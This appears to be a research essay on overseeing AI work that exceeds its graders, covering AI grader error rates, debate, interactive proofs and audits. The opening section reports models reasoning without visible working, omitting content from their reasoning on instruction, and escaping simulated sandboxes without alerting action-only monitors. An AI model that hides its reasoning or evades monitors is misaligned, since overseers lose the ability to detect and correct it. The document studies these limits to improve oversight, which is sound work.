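The argument also applies to fewer problems as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems that models could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. The AIME gives students an average of 12 minutes per problem, so a model like Astra can probably solve many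 AIME problems without written working. Its written solutions may be valid, but the difficulty of the problems is no longer a reason to think the solutions are faithful.

Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. The Stack reports that OpenAI's model card for Astra describes shorter reasoning that often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs.

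Monitoring actions instead of reasoning has also become less reliable. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor given only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. It refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

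Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. Research at OpenAI suggests why. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that are better at predicting text after pretraining alone also reason better without writing, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. Measures of these two abilities are imperfect guides to how easily a monitor can catch a model, but developers are unlikely to give up either kind of training, since both make models more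 capable.

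## Grading work that the overseer could not have produced

Nearly all the error rates so far come from tasks with an answer key, a reference solution or an expert who could mark the work. When a model stronger than its graders works on a problem that has no key, an answer checker has nothing to compare the answer with. A majority vote among models can stand in for the key, but the models may share a mistake. A proof checker works as well as before if somebody can write the right formal statement. A test suite needs expected results, and if no person can supply them, a model has to write the tests.

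Models are still bad at writing checks for tasks. *Veritas* (2026) tested AI systems that write checks for 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The paper's own system rejected 97% of submissions that did nothing and 89% of solutions that were incomplete or corrupted, but it accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a minority of the generated checks caused most of the false rejections. In one batch of 222 checks, about 70 failed every submission, right or wrong. A developer with one known correct solution would notice such a check immediately, but a developer without one could not tell from the results whether the check was broken or the task was too hard for any model.

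What remains is to have a person or an AI grader read the work.

### When checking is easier than producing

Reading an answer can be enough to grade it if checking the answer is easier than finding it. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes many trial divisions, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions factoring and certain optimisation problems. For example, suppose we want the largest possible x + y, given that 2x + y ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 5. Choosing x = 1 and y = 2 gives 3. Adding the two conditions gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y cannot exceed 3.

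In both cases the solver gives a short certificate, a fixed procedure checks it, and a wrong certificate always fails. The overseer doesn't need to know how the solver found it. A formal proof has the same advantage. One 199-page paper in OpenAI's October 2026 release limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie, which matters for the spacing of prime numbers. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function. A reader who trusts the proof checker can read those nine lines instead of the 199 pages.

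A long prose argument is not a certificate in this sense. It leaves out steps, and a reader who can't fill one in doesn't know whether the author skipped something routine or something that nobody can prove. A wrong argument also doesn't fail automatically, because somebody has to find the fault.

Some evidence suggests that checking is easier even for such arguments. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models solve difficult mathematics problems and then judge each step of their own solutions. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so a higher score for judging means only that the model rejected more wrong steps than right ones, and it could still have missed most of the errors.

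### A grader that falls behind

The earlier example of a grader that rejected fewer wrong solutions as the solvers got stronger comes from the study by Zhou and colleagues. They used 15 models, each as both a solver and a grader, on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning questions. Each model attempted every question 64 times, and the researchers selected eight of those attempts for grading, half of them correct where possible. The grader saw the question and the solution but no reference answer, and it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers had the answer keys, so they could count the grader's errors. To compare solvers fairly, they measured rejection rates only on questions that every solver had got wrong at least once.

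Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong math solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the graders showed the same pattern. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as a missed case, and then reason consistently from it.

Suppose the weaker solver is right 40% of the time and the stronger one 80%, and the grader accepts every right solution. The grader's acceptance then raises the chance that a solution is right from 40% to 68% for the weaker solver, but only from 80% to 83% for the stronger one. Most of the confidence in the stronger solver's work has to come from its past record, which exists only because the earlier questions had answer keys.

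On the hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% as the graders became more capable. Graders often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they also rejected right solutions because their own answers were wrong. The study used models that are old by late 2026, and it counted a solution as right if its final answer was right, whatever the reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B may also share blind spots with Qwen3-32B, which comes from the same developer.

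Newer models still miss many issues. *K2-Horizon* (2026) asked 11 models to referee 200 papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra did best, finding 77.4% of the issues, but it found every issue in only 46% of the papers and got only 42.0% of the issues exactly right. All 11 models missed the same 72 issues. They were worst at noticing when a paper's prose claims more than its mathematics supports, catching this 35% of the time on average.

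### First Proof

The best record of the effort people need to check such work comes from First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians. In February 2026 it released ten problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not yet published, and gave anyone a week to try them with AI. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems solved at least six of the ten, but that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

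For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 experts as referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that each solution could be up to 12 pages long and was labelled with an animal's name instead of the system's. At least two referees read each solution and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. They classed an error as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it and would not need to check the correction. The editors then combined the ratings into one verdict per solution.

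| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions were flawless or needed only minor revisions, and they covered seven of the ten problems. (ProofCouncil submitted nothing for one problem because of a technical failure, and technical errors also corrupted Momus's run.)

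The organisers describe small disagreements among the referees. One referee thought a solution was flawless, while another thought it needed minor revisions. A second solution was harder to grade because it relied on a "fact" that it claimed was in the literature, but one of its citations covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They considered asking for major revisions but eventually rejected the solution. Experts can therefore agree that an argument fails without knowing whether its conclusion is true.

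Many solutions gave meticulous detail on routine steps and little on the hardest ones. One solution quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to a paper that does not contain it. Another relied on a result that holds "almost everywhere" but cited it as holding everywhere. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble finding that error.

Thirty referees spent two days grading, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced its ten solutions for $117. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, calling the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task", and adds that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Even some of the correct solutions took a mathematician hours to decipher, according to Moskowitz.

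AI systems have improved quickly since then. First Proof (2026) reports that in the third batch, in October, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Together, the systems tested solved all ten. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a system that declined to answer got 0, so a system could lose points by submitting a wrong solution. Even so, according to the scores in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a Claude-based system that declined five problems got only three of the other five right. The writing improved less. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average scores for exposition, and poor exposition makes a solution slower to check.

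The amount of such work is growing faster than the number of referees. OpenAI's October release covers 372 open problems, and Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results come with a complete formal proof. That leaves about 215 without one. Refereeing those at the June rate would take more than 300 expert-days, even if none were longer than First Proof's 12 pages. Some results also depend on others. A 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem uses two other new results from the same release, so a referee would have to check those as well.

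### Checking every step and every citation

One way to reduce the work is to divide an argument into pieces that a weaker grader can handle. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built an AI agent that splits a proof into steps and marks them all "open". It rewrites each step in more detail, following the same reasoning, and lists separately what comes from earlier in the proof, what comes from outside it, and what is routine.

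The agent records every outside theorem in a ledger, with its exact statement, a proof or precise source, and a note on why it applies. It marks a step "verified" only when every part of the step is supported. To mark a step "flawed", it must identify a specific error, such as a false statement, and confirm the error on a second look. It accepts the proof if it verifies every step, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five successive rounds.

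Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs of problems from First Proof's first batch. Experts had already judged these proofs. Rejecting an invalid proof counted as a success only if the agent also located a faulty step. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one overall judgment | 8.3 | 7.7 |
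| Codex 5.4, one overall judgment | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4, steps and theorem ledger | 8 | 10 |

The agent was the only one of the four methods to catch all the invalid proofs, including one by Google's system Aletheia that the other three accepted. But reading sentence by sentence also gave 18 correct verdicts out of 21, so the ledger's only advantage was catching one more invalid proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when Sun just asked it to find any flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen discussions of these problems in training, and discarded runs of the agent that showed signs of having seen them too.

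The agent failed to verify three valid proofs because they relied on unstated conventions. Two of them divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which specialists assume are positive, but the stated conditions allow zeros. An overseer worried about accepting invalid proofs would prefer this kind of mistake, though it would send many valid proofs back to the experts.

The method assumes that the grader can expand every valid step and will fail to expand an invalid one. The second assumption is weaker because the same model writes the expansion and decides whether it is sound. The model may find a real theorem online and overlook a condition that the proof doesn't meet. Sun's agent doesn't recheck steps for errors once it has verified them.

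A larger test of a related method gave less impressive results. *Theoria* (2026) either certifies an answer by checking the reasoning step by step or declines to certify it. On 185 questions from the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, it certified 105 answers, 96 of them right, and declined 80, 34 of them wrong. It certified about two-thirds of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones. These figures cover only final answers, so some of the 96 may rest on invalid reasoning.

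### Debate before a weaker judge

An overseer can reward a second capable model for finding the flaw instead of asking a grader to find it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Training rewards the winner, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

The judge does not need to follow the whole argument. If one debater defends a proof of about 1,000 steps, the other can say which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, only one step is left to judge. In the First Proof solution that misquoted a theorem, the opponent could quote the sentence that says "almost everywhere". A judge who knew nothing of the field could see that this differs from "everywhere", but could not tell whether the difference matters.

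Debate works if a false claim is harder to defend than to attack, if the judge can decide the narrow question the debate ends on, and if the debaters don't cooperate against the judge. The best-known evidence comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Judges answered questions about stories they could not read, after hearing two models that could read them debate the answer. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without one.

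But those judges lacked information rather than ability, and the debaters could supply it by quoting the story. A proof is different because the judge can already see all of it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate helped when the judge was missing a text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

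The main objection is that a dishonest debater can hide an error so well that the honest debater knows the conclusion is false but not which of many plausible steps is wrong. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described these obfuscated arguments after experiments with human debaters. The search by halves fails on them at the first round, because nobody can say which half contains the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate in which the honest side can win without doing much more work than its opponent. Their guarantee holds only if small errors in estimating how likely each step is to be true don't change the conclusion much, which may not be true of a long proof.

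### Checks with a known chance of error

For some claims, a weak checker can limit the chance of being fooled, however capable the claimant is. Suppose someone tells a colour-blind checker that two pens differ in colour. The checker holds the pens behind their back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the claimant can always tell, but if the pens are identical, the claimant can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

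This is an interactive proof, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. The checker still can't see colours but ends up with good reason to believe a claim about them. The checker's own coin flips limit the error whatever the claimant is like, a protection that an AI grader lacks. The checker must keep the flips secret until the claimant answers, because a claimant who could see them would always pass.

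A similar check works for large calculations. Suppose a model multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and reports the product C. The checker can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million steps, while repeating the multiplication by the ordinary method takes a billion. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. Twenty rounds, each with a new random column, take about 60 million steps and leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a wrong product.

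The best evidence for interactive proofs is a 1990 theorem by Adi Shamir, which shows that they exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include whether the first player can force a win in many board games of limited length. But the claim has to be in a precise form that the checker can compute with. Prose arguments usually aren't, and translating them brings back the problem of whether the formal version means the same thing.

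Checking a random sample of the steps in an ordinary proof gives no comparable guarantee. If one step of a 100-step proof is wrong, a grader who checks ten steps at random will miss the error 90% of the time. Shamir's method avoids this problem by turning the claim into algebra. If the claim is false, the prover is forced into errors that a random test is very likely to reveal.

### Testing a grader without a key

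An overseer relying on an AI grader still needs to know its error rates. One way to estimate them is to plant errors in work that experts consider sound and count how many the grader misses. This is easy to do, and the right verdict is known in advance. But it measures how well the grader detects planted errors, and a capable model's own mistakes may be harder to notice. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested its answer grader on constructed cases that included wrong options and empty answers. Such a test can expose a broken grader, but passing it is little evidence that the grader would catch subtle flaws.

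Errors that experts have found in real work avoid this problem. *SnapJudge* (2026) took proofs from withdrawn conference submissions in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw, and compared them with proofs that reviewers had described as correct. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the severity of each proof's worst defect from 0 to 10. A flawed proof got a higher score than a correct one with probability 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. The grader can therefore help a referee decide what to read first. The figure doesn't show how many flawed proofs would get past a given cut-off score.

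Auditing a random sample of accepted work is the most direct way to estimate how much of it is sound, because it doesn't require separate rates for false acceptance and false rejection. Suppose experts check 10 randomly chosen solutions that the grader accepted and find no errors. If about 26% of the accepted solutions were unsound, this would still happen 5% of the time, so the audit rules out only error rates above about 26% at 95% confidence (one-sided).

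| Audited acceptances, all sound | Highest error rate still plausible | Expert-days at First Proof's June rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 15 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 45 |
| 59 | 5% | 90 |
| 299 | 1% | 450 |

The same arithmetic applies to Sun's 10 invalid proofs. If they were a random sample, an agent that caught all 10 could still miss 26% of such proofs. Running the agent three times adds little evidence, since it gave the same verdicts each time.

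Even a large audit can miss a rare failure. If one accepted solution in 1,000 contains a serious error, an audit of 299 accepted solutions has a 74% chance of finding no such errors. An audit also goes out of date when a new model produces the work. Zhou and colleagues' grader became far less reliable when only the solver changed.

To save expert time, an overseer may send experts only the hard cases, such as those where repeated runs of the grader disagree. This finds more errors per hour but can't replace the random sample, because errors that every run misses will be among the solutions that looked easy. Suppose a grader accepts 1,000 solutions, of which 100 look hard. Experts check 30 of the hard ones and find six wrong, which suggests about 20 errors among the 100. They also check 30 of the other 900 and find none wrong. An error rate of 9.5% is still plausible for those 900, which would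 mean about 85 more errors.

Experts also make mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, the set of human step labels, are wrong. If a grader and an expert disagree, a second expert who hasn't seen either verdict can help show which was mistaken.

All these tests need people who can recognise sound work. If no expert can, an overseer can only assume that the error rates measured on easier work still apply, or wait for later evidence. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 within days of its October release. An overseer with a grader's verdicts recorded on the day of release could count how many of those 17 proofs the grader had flagged, but not how many errors nobody has found yet.
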